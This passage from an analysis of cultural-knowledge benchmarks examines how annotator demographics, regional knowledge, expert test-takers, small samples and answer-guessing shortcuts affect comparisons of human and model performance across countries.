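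These studies don't clearly show that stronger models track human difficulty better, though later models may differ. On ENEM, the best correlation for o3 was 0.31, the same as for Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, although two other small models did much worse. Across Tang and colleagues' 29 tasks, the correlation with human accuracy is about 0.7 for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, even though Llama's scores are generally much lower.

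### Who the human test-takers are

Human scores are comparable between countries only if the people tested are comparable, and often they aren't. Among CulturalBench's annotators, 69% of those for North Africa were under 30 and 53% were students, compared with 27% and 13% for North America. Young annotators might not know an old wedding custom, so a question about it could be dropped from the North African set while a similar North American question was kept. The instructions and questions were in English, which probably excluded many residents of countries such as Bangladesh, where fewer than 30 suitable annotators were active on the recruitment platform.

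The filter's results also depend on who counts as a local. Some questions about Welsh customs initially failed because people living elsewhere in the United Kingdom didn't know the answers. Chiu and colleagues gave such questions to people in Wales, and gave questions about particular groups in the United States to members of those groups. The recruitment platform didn't allow this for most other countries, so questions whose answers were known only in one part of India or Nigeria were more likely to fail. The British and American sets may therefore contain more regional questions, which could make them harder for models.

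Experts and enthusiasts may know much more than ordinary residents. *Global PIQA*'s Mandarin speaker was one of its authors, and the students in Tang and colleagues' study had studied for the exams. Such people are well suited to finding faulty questions, but their scores probably underestimate how hard the questions are for the general population. Comparing experts in one country with ordinary residents in another would make the second country's questions look harder than they are.

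With only a few test-takers, adding questions doesn't make the average score much more precise. The five students' scores on SAT algebra had a standard deviation of 14 points, so their average had a standard error of about 6 points. If two countries each had five test-takers who varied that much, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 9 points, no matter how many questions they answered. People vary less on everyday customs than on algebra, but precise comparisons would still need dozens of people per country.

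Residents' results also can't show how easily someone without local knowledge could guess an answer, because residents already know it. Chiu and colleagues found that a simple program could answer 40% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 25% by chance, without reading the questions themselves. It chose the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, such as chopsticks for China. If this shortcut works better for one country than for another, models may score higher on the first without knowing more about it, while residents do equally well on both. Testing people from other countries would help detect this, since they would also do better where the options make the answer easy to guess.
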